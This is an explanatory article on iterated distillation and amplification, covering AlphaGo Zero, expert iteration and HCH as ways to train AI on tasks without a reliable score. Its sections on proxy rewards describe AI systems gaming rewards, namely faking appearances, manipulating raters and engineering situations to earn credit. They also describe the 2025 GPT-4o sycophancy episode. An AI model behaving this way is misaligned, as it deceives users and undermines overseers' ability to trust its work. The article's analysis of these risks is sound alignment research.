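# Iterated distillation and amplification, and how to judge answers to tasks that have no score

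## What problem was the scheme meant to solve?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a scheme for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do well nor grade reliably. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it between 2016 and 2018. It alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person, or a model standing in for the person, combines many calls to an AI model to get a better answer than a single call gives. In distillation, the model learns to produce that better answer directly. If the cycle works as intended, repeating it produces a model that is far more capable than the person who began it and still does what that person wants.

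The idea began in essays by Paul Christiano. *Capability amplification* (2019) is a republication of one from 2 October 2016. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published on 19 October 2017, compares the scheme to a program that had taught itself to play Go. A year later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the scheme a precise form in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and ran the first experiments on it. They called it iterated amplification. OpenAI announced the work on 22 October 2018 in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which described the idea as being in its very early stages, with experiments only on toy problems.

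### Some machine-learning terms

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies examples with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels.

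Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it the right answers. The model acts and receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The model learns by trial which actions lead to high reward, though the reward may arrive long after the action that produced it. The rule the model uses to choose its actions is called its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy as a function π, where π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. In Go, s is the position on the board and a is a move.

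A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It also has a policy, where s is the text so far and a is the next token. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this training. The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses, which is supervised learning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them by various reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that this second stage gives the model feedback on how useful or correct its own answer was, whereas fine-tuning only shows it good answers by others.

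All of this assumes that something can do the rating.

### Where a training signal comes from

Labels, demonstrations and rewards are all training signals, used to evaluate a model's output during training. Textbook machine learning tends to take the signal as given and focus on how to learn from it. In practice someone or something has to produce the signal, and Christiano and his co-authors sorted tasks by what could produce it.

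For some tasks, a program can provide the training signal, which is then called "algorithmic". A program can count the score at the end of a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order, and it can do so millions of times at almost no cost. For other tasks, no such program exists but a person can provide the signal, which is then called "human". For example, anyone can label a picture as a cat or a dog, though nobody can write down the rule that separates them. When a task is awkward to label, a person can demonstrate it or judge the model's attempt.

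Then there are tasks "beyond human scale", where a person can neither perform the task nor judge the performance. The paper offers one example for each combination of signal and training method:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

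The columns sort tasks by the training signal available, not by difficulty. Go is much harder than labelling photographs, and programs play it better than any human, yet its training signal is easy to produce because a finished game has a winner. A transit system belongs in the last column because nobody can reliably judge how good a design is. The same is true of economic policy and of managing the security of a large computer network, which also involves far more information than one person can take in.

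In 2018 most machine learning fell into two of the six cells, supervised learning from human labels and reinforcement learning with a scripted reward. Learning a reward from human judgements was only starting. It is now ordinary practice and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a language model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this process as a normal part of building such systems.

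Developers have also moved some of the work back toward the first column. A reward model's scores are noisy, and a language model in training can learn to exploit their errors. For that reason, according to *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2025), it has become common to use verifiable rewards, which come from a reliable check such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Far more work now falls in the first two columns than before, but neither change provides a way to check a transit plan.

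### Why not wait and see?

Suppose a city wants an AI system to say which of two transit system designs is better. One could train a model to imitate the verdicts of human planners, but Christiano and colleagues object that those verdicts may be very far from the best ones, and the model would learn the planners' errors too. One could instead build transit systems, see how they fare over the long run, and train the model to predict the results, but new data points would then arrive with a delay of ten years.

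In the toy experiments of the same paper, supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples to learn puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. Transit systems open far too rarely to supply that many examples. Records of old systems help somewhat, but they are few and of little use for judging a design unlike anything yet built. Outcomes are also hard to interpret. A line may run empty because the planners designed it badly, or because the factory at the end of it closed in year six.

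Even after the ten years are up, someone still has to judge whether the transit system is good. Ridership, cost and delays are facts, but whether they add up to a good system depends on how the city weighs benefits to one district against costs to another, and on which risks it will accept. Christiano and his co-authors point out that comparing the designs takes value judgements of this kind. Go doesn't have this difficulty, because its rules settle what counts as winning before the game starts.

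Long-run consequences may still be exactly what we care about. Christiano allowed in 2016 that consequences over years or decades might serve as a philosophical definition of the problem, but he objected that they are of little use as a practical definition for machine learning.

### Why not use a quick substitute?

When the real result is slow or hard to see, the usual remedy is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. The paper's example is user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and probably goes along with the long-term benefit to society that is hard to measure. But a capable system trained hard to maximize satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The authors treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

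An answer's proxy score can be written as P = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the measurement error. Among a handful of ordinary answers, the one with the highest P is quite likely to have a high Q. But training searches through an enormous number of possible answers, and a large E raises the score as much as a large Q. If flattering the rater is easier than improving the work, the search will drift toward flattery. Past some point, P may keep rising while Q falls, which is called over-optimization. For example, a transit planner rewarded for the mayor's satisfaction with its reports has a strong incentive to write confidently and produce attractive maps, whether or not they make the plan better.

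OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began rolling the update back on 28 April.

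The episode is only suggestive evidence about proxies. OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause, so nobody can say how much the buttons contributed. The review before launch is more informative. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Those users were giving much the same kind of approval as the buttons, so the trial was likely to miss the same problems as the reward.

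*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for people's well-being, makes a recent version of this complaint. It says that rewarding short-term approval predictably leads to sycophancy, because affirming answers tend to score well in short-term evaluations.

### Capable or safe

If no reward captures what we want from a transit planner, we could stop rewarding outcomes and have the model do only what a sensible person would do. This is a workable option with a real drawback, and IDA is meant to avoid the choice between rewarding outcomes and imitating people.

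A personal assistant is a familiar example. Broad reinforcement learning is at one end of the range. The assistant acts as it sees fit, the user periodically reports how satisfied they are with the results, and the assistant trains to maximize the sum of those rewards over time. It isn't limited to methods a human would think of, so it can become much better than any human assistant. But the reward is a proxy for what the user wants, and the same freedom lets the assistant find strategies that score well and that the user would hate. Even a small error in the objective can lead to a result far from what the user wanted, because a strong optimizer will pursue whatever scores highest.

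With inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant would try to work out the true objective by watching people and inferring what reward they seem to be pursuing. A broad version would try to recover a person's deep, long-term values. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this approach is enough for tasks beyond human scale. It would need a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would prefer if they could think without their usual limits. Data can never show which model is right, because nobody observes a person's true preferences directly.

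Narrow methods are at the other end. The simplest is imitation learning, in which the model learns to act as a human expert would. Narrow inverse reinforcement learning infers only people's near-term aims, such as finding a free hour for a meeting, assuming that people pursue them fairly sensibly. In narrow reinforcement learning, an overseer, the person supervising the model, scores each step by how reasonable it looks, without waiting to see its results.

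These methods keep the model within the range of known human behaviour, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. A model rewarded for taking reasonable steps might create situations in which its steps will look especially reasonable, like someone who causes a disaster to get credit for the rescue. How serious this problem is depends largely on how far ahead the model optimises for reward, because a model with a short horizon gains little by creating such situations.

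Narrow methods limit ability. A model that imitates a transit planner can work faster than the planner and run in a thousand copies, but each copy judges a design about as well as the planner does. A model that imitates many specialists may know more than any one of them, but imitation gives it no reason to judge better than the people it learns from. Christiano said explicitly in 2016 that he wanted AI systems to improve on human judgement. He also wanted more than actions that merely look good to humans.

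IDA was meant to build a model that is much more capable than the best humans and also aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its user wants. The goal was to do this even if narrow training is the only kind we can trust to produce an aligned model.

Christiano proposed keeping the training narrow while repeatedly improving what the model imitates. He would look for a procedure that makes any policy somewhat better, typically by applying the policy many times, instead of trying to define good behaviour. The model would learn to copy the improved policy, and the procedure would then be applied to the new model. AlphaGo Zero had already far surpassed human players at Go by copying the results of its own search in this way, though each of its games ended with a winner.

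## How does AlphaGo Zero teach itself Go?

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but it may take a hundred moves to find out whether a move was good.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had started by learning to predict the moves in human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random play and was given little more than the rules, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

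### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, f, whose adjustable numbers go by the name θ. The network takes in a position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. This list is a policy, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The output v is a value function, a single number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

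Training begins with random values of θ, so at first both outputs are noise.

### One move of search

AlphaGo Zero chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest p. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, where the current position is the root and each legal move is a branch leading to another position. For every move a from a position s, the tree records three numbers: the network's prior probability P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions the search has reached through that move.

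During training the program runs 1,600 simulations for each move it plays, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), then does the same at the next position, choosing for both players, until it comes to a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position once, giving a p for the moves from there and a v for the position itself. If the game is already over at that point, the program scores it by the rules instead.
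3. The program goes back up the path. It adds one to the visit count of each move along the way and updates each Q with the new value.

The term U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention:

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from the root. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 15 visits and an average value of 0.20. The bonus is about 0.07 for A and 0.19 for B, so the totals are 0.17 and 0.39, and the next simulation tries B. The network gave A the higher prior, but B has the higher average value so far, and the search is shifting towards it. If B's average falls with more visits, the search will shift back.

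After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, and uses them to pick its move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search might try even moves with very low priors.

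Moves chosen using the search probabilities π are usually much stronger than moves chosen using the raw probabilities p, although both come from the same network. The search runs the network on many positions instead of one, and a mistake that is hard to spot on the current board may be obvious six moves later.

### What the network learns from a game

When a game ends, the program has a record of every position s in it, together with the search probabilities π at that position and the result z. The result is +1 if the player to move at s went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

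l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² pushes v towards the actual result of the game, z. If the network gives a position v = 0.6 and the player goes on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, compared with (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the player wins.

The term −πᵀ log p, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals π, so minimizing it moves p towards the search's choices. Suppose the search gave 70% to one move and 30% to another. A network that gave them 20% and 80% would have a cross-entropy loss of 1.19, while one that matched the search would have a loss of 0.61.

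The last part, c‖θ‖², penalises large values of θ, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. Here c is 0.0001 and is a different constant from the c in the search.

Each update takes the form of supervised learning, with π and z as the labels, but the program makes the labels itself by searching and playing. The z label is crude, because a player who is ahead for 150 moves and then blunders and loses gets a −1 for every position. This noise tends to average out over many games, and the three-day run generated 4.9 million games.

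The new network then guides the search in the next batch of games, which gives better values of π to learn from, and so on. As a safeguard, Silver and colleagues had the latest network play 400 games against the best one so far every 1,000 training steps, and it replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of them. The safeguard seems to be optional, since AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, did without it.

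### How much the search adds

The Elo scale rates players by their results against each other, and a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. After a longer run of 40 days with a larger network, Silver and colleagues held a tournament that included the network on its own, playing whichever move had the highest p:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
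| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the program's rating. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post on the program's successor, puts the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human players, so the network alone would rate well below them.

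The gap somewhat overstates how much the search contributed in training, because the tournament allowed five seconds a move, more than ten times as long as the training games. But it also leaves out what the network had already learned. The network alone plays nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors, and it learned to do so by copying searches and predicting winners.

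Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts, which produced a weaker player. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54% of the human moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to train.

### Improving a policy and evaluating it

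The paper calls search a policy improvement operator because it takes the policy p and returns a better one, π. It calls self-play a policy evaluation operator because playing a whole game with π and recording who won measures how well π does from each position in the game. The improved policy π is the training target for p, and the winner is the target for v. Alternating between improvement and evaluation is a classic reinforcement learning method called policy iteration.

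The search depends on the evaluation being roughly right. Suppose the network overrates positions in which a large group of its stones is doomed. Unless the search looks far enough ahead to see the capture, it will steer towards such positions, π will favour the moves that lead to them, and p will learn to favour those moves too. More searching to the same depth would repeat the mistake. But the program plays those games to the end and loses them, so the recorded z is −1, v falls for positions of that kind, and later searches avoid them.

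### Where the winner comes from

The correction works because z doesn't depend on the network's estimate of who is winning. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves if they never do, and a short program can then score the board. Silver and colleagues used Tromp–Taylor scoring in training because the usual Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. An untrained program can stop a game at almost any point, so it needs a rule that gives a winner for any board.

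Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that someone wins a game of Go even if both sides play badly or at random. This lets the program start with no skill, and open-ended tasks have no equivalent.

The result of a badly played game still carries a good deal of information, though less than that of a well-played one, since a position that random players usually win may be hopeless against a strong opponent. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, tested this on 6 by 6 boards with three simpler games, Othello, Connect Four and Gobang. They ran a tree search with no neural network, which evaluated positions only by playing random moves to the end and seeing who won. With only 100 such games per move, the search beat a random player between 97.0% and 99.6% of the time.

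They also used random games early in training, because an untrained network gives the search roughly random values. For the first five of 100 rounds, they replaced the network's values with the results of random games, or blended the two. On Gobang, the players trained this way were around 150 Elo points ahead of those trained without random games. On Othello, replacing the values made little difference, but a blend that also included another search technique did help.

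AlphaGo Zero does rely on its own estimate of who is winning in one case, when it resigns. To save computing time, it resigns when the search's value for its position drops below a threshold, so the label z for that game rests on the program's estimate. Silver and colleagues could let the estimate replace the real result because they kept measuring how often it was wrong. They made the program play 10% of its games to the end regardless, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game it could have won.

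### No rollouts in the search

AlphaGo Zero's search does not use rollouts, which are fast games played out to the end from the current position. Each simulation stops as soon as it reaches a new position, and the search uses the network's v in place of a game result. Earlier programs used rollouts in their search to estimate who was ahead, and AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee combined them with a value network. DeepMind's announcement of the program, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), lists the absence of rollouts among its differences from earlier versions. Christiano's essay describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins", which may wrongly suggest that each search plays games to the end.

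The LessWrong user fig went through the discrepancy in detail in *fig's shortform*. As fig observes, the phrase appears in a description of the amplification step, while the finished games belong to policy evaluation. This weakens the possible defence that "rollout" means the self-play game itself, which does run to a finish.

The distinction matters for applying the method to other tasks. The search relies entirely on the network's own estimates, except in the few simulations that reach a finished position. Training then uses the true result of the game to correct v.

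*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program whose search always uses the network's value, even at positions where the game is over. MuZero uses the actual winner only as a training target. At Go it slightly outperformed AlphaZero, whose search did use the true result at finished positions. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this change, but it shows that a program can play at a superhuman level without using any true results in its search.

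### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the same method independently and stated it in a general form, which they called expert iteration. It has an apprentice, which is a fast policy such as a neural network, and an expert, which is a slower and stronger procedure that makes use of the apprentice. One round goes like this:

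1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert works out what to do in each of them.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the expert, which makes the expert stronger.

The expert's lead over the apprentice it uses limits how much the next apprentice can improve in each round. The next apprentice improves by less than that lead because it imitates the expert imperfectly.

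The method was tested on Hex, a game where two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. First, a network was trained to imitate an ordinary tree search. The network alone played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. With the network guiding it, the search beat the original version in 97% of games. The guided search took twice as long, but when the original search was given twice as many simulations, it won only 56% of games against the version without the extra simulations.

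They also compared two ways of imitating the search. One network learned only which move the search chose, and another learned what share of the search's visits each move received, as AlphaGo Zero's network does. The two were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on the positions where the choice matters.

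Later apprentices, which did no searching, comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds. The final expert won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a championship-winning program with hand-written knowledge of Hex, when both ran 10,000 simulations a move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

None of the four steps requires knowing who won. In Hex, the expert that Anthony and colleagues built did use game results. Its search, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, used rollouts, and they later added a value function trained on the results of the apprentice's games. The loop would run just as well with an expert that had no access to results, and the apprentice would then learn that expert's mistakes along with its skill.

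## How does iterated distillation and amplification work?

IDA runs the same loop as expert iteration, but the expert is a human overseer, H, instead of a search. The apprentice is an AI model, and H can consult many copies of it before answering. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the model to AlphaGo Zero's move prior and the overseer's work to its tree search. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) adds a counterpart for the rules of the game.

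| AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
|---|---|
| The move prior p, from one pass through the network | The model's answer, from one call |
| Tree search, which runs the network on many positions | H, who puts many questions to copies of the model |
| Training p to match the search's choices | Training the model to match the answers H arrives at |
| The rules of Go, which fix what follows each move | A learned model of the steps people take when they reason |
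| The winner, which corrects the value function v | No counterpart |

Tree search applies the same algorithm to every position, but H decides afresh how to use the copies on each question, so the size of the improvement depends on H's skill at delegating. A bigger difference is that IDA, in its simplest form, has no value function and no finished games from which to learn one. A comment under the 2017 essay acknowledges that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable, and gives that as part of the reason for running experiments on IDA.

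### The loop

One round of the scheme fits on a line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Here A is the current model, and Amplify(H, A) is the system that consists of H, many copies of A and any aids H finds useful, such as a notebook. Distill trains a new model on that system's decisions, and the arrow means that the new model replaces the old one. The loop can start from a model with random parameters. Such a model gives H no help, so the first round amounts to learning from H alone.

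Take the personal assistant again. H is a skilled human assistant, and the first useful model, A[0], learns by imitation to do the job as H would. It reads instructions, writes emails and arranges meetings. (This assumes much better imitation learning than existed when Christiano proposed the scheme.)

In round one, H plans a client's week with the help of several copies of A[0]. One looks for the best time for a recurring team meeting, another chooses lunch, and another balances the client's budget. Each result is about as good as H would have produced with more time, and H combines them into better decisions than an unaided person could. A[1] is then trained to reproduce those decisions in one call.

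In round two, H does the same with copies of A[1]. Each copy can do what H and a staff did together in round one, so H can hand over larger tasks, such as the client's move to another city. A[2] trains on the decisions H makes with their help.

Suppose that H uses three copies in every round and that training loses no capability. A[1] then does the work of 4 people, H and three assistants. A[2] does the work of 13, because each of H's three assistants now does the work of 4. A[10] does the work of 88,573 people, and if the models are all the same size, a call to it takes no more compute than a call to A[0].

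### H, H′ and X

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues turned this loop into a concrete procedure for training a model, X, to answer questions. To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion, Q₁, and gets an answer, A₁. H can use A₁ to choose the next subquestion, Q₂, and continues until X has given a fixed number, k, of subanswers. Then H writes the final answer, A.

A research agenda from DeepMind, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), illustrates this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. H could ask for Denmark's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. If the answers were six million people, one pineapple a year and one week, H would estimate about 115,000 pineapples. H needs to know how to combine the three numbers, but can do so without knowing any of them beforehand.

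X needs far more answered questions than a person could work through, so a second model, H′, learns to stand in for H. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the program saves a transcript of every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict what H will do next, whether that is to ask another subquestion or to give the final answer.
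3. H′ takes H's place and answers a large number of questions with X's help.
4. X trains by supervised learning on the questions and answers from step 3.

H′ learns only how to split a question and combine the pieces, while X has to learn to solve whole problems, so H′ should need far fewer examples. But H′ has to keep learning throughout, because H's behaviour changes as X improves. At first X returns nonsense and H can answer only the questions that need no help, so an H′ trained only on transcripts from this stage would learn to ignore X. X then learns those simple answers, H starts to use them in slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

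The answers X learns from keep changing, because they improve as X improves. To make them more stable, Christiano and colleagues used an average of X's recent versions in step 3 instead of the latest one.

The procedure can also handle material too long for H to read. Suppose the question is about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H can split the question into smaller ones about parts of the document without having read all of it, and copies of X can split those further, until each question can be answered by looking up a single fact.

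None of the four processes scores an answer, so the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the results. To compare two transit systems, H might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Construction then splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this project differs from them. To answer the original question, H has to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable one, and X learns to weigh them as H does.

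Splitting a task among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, their answer is still worth learning from.

### A worked example

One of the toy tasks in the 2018 paper shows how X gets from easy questions to hard ones. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each number in a list to a number in the same list, with no two going to the same place. Here is one for the numbers 1 to 8:

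| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Applying σ once to 1 gives 4, and applying it again gives 7, so σ²(1) = 7. The task is to say where a number ends up after many steps, for example σ¹³(1). H splits every such question by one of two rules, depending on whether the number of steps is even or odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

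σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3. H then asks for σ⁶(3), and X answers 8. The last step is σ(8), which is 5, so H answers 5. Following the table for 13 steps gives the same result: 4, 7, 2, 8, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 8, 5.

H didn't need X for the last step. Christiano and colleagues treat single applications of σ as "primitive questions", to which H immediately gets the correct answer. These lookups make H's answers depend on the real σ.

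At the start X knows nothing, and H can work out only the powers that need nothing but lookups. Each round then roughly doubles the reach:

| Round | Powers H can work out | What H uses besides lookups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | Nothing |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | X's answers for powers 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | X's answers for powers 4 to 7 |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | X's answers for powers 8 to 15 |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | X's answers for powers 16 to 31 |

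X can learn the 13th power in round three because it depends on the 6th, which X learned in round two, and the 6th depends on the 3rd, which X learned in round one. In actual training the rounds overlap, and X's accuracy rises first on the low powers and then on the higher ones.

This only works if X trains on the subquestions as well as the questions of interest. An X that had never trained on 6th powers could not help with the 13th power. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the mix of training questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing.

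Mistakes at one level also cause mistakes at the next level up. If X gets 98% of 6th powers right and its errors are independent, both of the 6th powers H uses will be right about 96% of the time. X then copies H's answers imperfectly. In the experiments, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, and X was less accurate than the amplified system it was copying.

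### One call instead of a tree

The 13th power splits into two 6th powers and a single step. Each 6th power splits into two 3rd powers, and each 3rd power into three single steps. The complete tree therefore has 13 lookups at the bottom, but in round three H makes only three requests, because X can already answer the two for 6th powers directly.

The same thing happens with any question that splits this way. X learns to copy H consulting an earlier X, which learned to copy H consulting a still earlier one. Each round adds a layer to the tree of people that X stands in for. If each question has k subquestions, the tree has 1 + k + k² + … people, with one more term for every round, but producing each training answer takes the same amount of work. This is why Christiano and colleagues describe the finished X as approximating the behaviour of "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

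X learns only from questions and final answers, so it doesn't contain a copy of the team. It may find its own way from question to answer, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it all at once.

However, a call to X involves a limited amount of computation, and Evans and colleagues point out that it is not generally possible to distil an exponentially large tree into one call. They give the example of multiplication, where a person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only single digits and tens are left. A small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call even from correct answers, so it won't learn to from its own answers. For such cases they suggest using the fast model where it is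 good enough and the slow, amplified system where it isn't.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, gave the ideal version of this tree a name. (The essay first appeared in January 2016.) He imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. The name HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". In the notation of the loop,

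HCH = Amplify(H, HCH)

so HCH is a point at which another round of amplification changes nothing. At the time, Christiano thought HCH was the best way to specify precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" would be, though he allowed that it had plenty of problems. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a model trained by imitation would arrive at HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

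The definition doesn't guarantee that the tree ever produces an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on the essay, described a policy that does end: answer what you can, and split anything too complicated into subquestions. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that three smaller results would settle it and give one to each of three copies. The copies split their own parts in the same way until the pieces are simple enough to prove.

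A second difficulty is that the equation may have more than one solution. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gives that answer, every copy is behaving as Hugh would, and the definition holds. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a class of solutions when questions can lead back to themselves, and that ruling out a bad one would take work.

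Permutations don't have this problem, because every subquestion has at most half as many steps as the question above it, so the chain must end in single steps. But the 2018 paper also had X find the shortest path between two points in a network, and there H's questions are circular. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second suggestion, which is sometimes a random neighbour of x, and keeps the better one according to X's distance estimates. H also checks that each suggestion is a neighbour of x, so the process depends partly on the actual network, but the distance estimates come from X.

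It is hard to say how much a tree of people could do. cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. That makes 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers, but said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. Nobody in the tree would understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across people who each see a tiny part.

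### Imitation or reward

X can also learn from the amplified system without copying it. Suppose X writes its own comparison of two transit systems. H then uses other copies of X to check the cost estimates and look for risks the comparison missed, and gives the comparison a mark. X trains by reinforcement learning to get higher marks. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification, and the copying version imitative amplification. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would need a reward.

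One argument for rewards is that judging an answer is usually easier than producing it. If people are better at recognising good ideas than at coming up with them, X may find good ideas that no person in the tree would have thought of. Rewards may also help when the amplified system becomes too capable for the model to imitate. A model that tries to copy a proof beyond its ability may reproduce the style of the proof with steps that don't follow from each other. If it trains on rewards instead, it can look for the best argument it can make.

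X may learn to give answers that H approves of but that don't work in practice. Hubinger warns that if a compelling idea takes years to prove useless, training on approval will look better than it is. Copies of X help H judge the answers, but they learned from the same kind of judgments, so they may share H's mistakes.

The two versions also approach different limits. Ideal imitation leads to HCH, a tree consisting entirely of people. With approval, the tree also has models between the people at every level, each trained on the approval of an H who relies on an earlier model of the same kind. Hubinger finds it much harder to guarantee anything about how such a tree would behave. The exception is when H's mark measures how close X's answer is to the one H would have given before seeing it. The limit is then HCH again, but this kind of approval is really imitation in another form.

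Christiano had already distinguished the two versions in the HCH essay. His intuition was that the reward version could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, and that the imitation version probably could not.

### What counts as amplification?

Researchers have applied the term "iterated amplification" to much more than H asking subquestions. DeepMind's agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposes recursive reward modeling, in which people judge the outcome of a model's work and other models help them by doing parts of the evaluation. It describes both this method and the imitation of expert reasoning as instances of iterated amplification.

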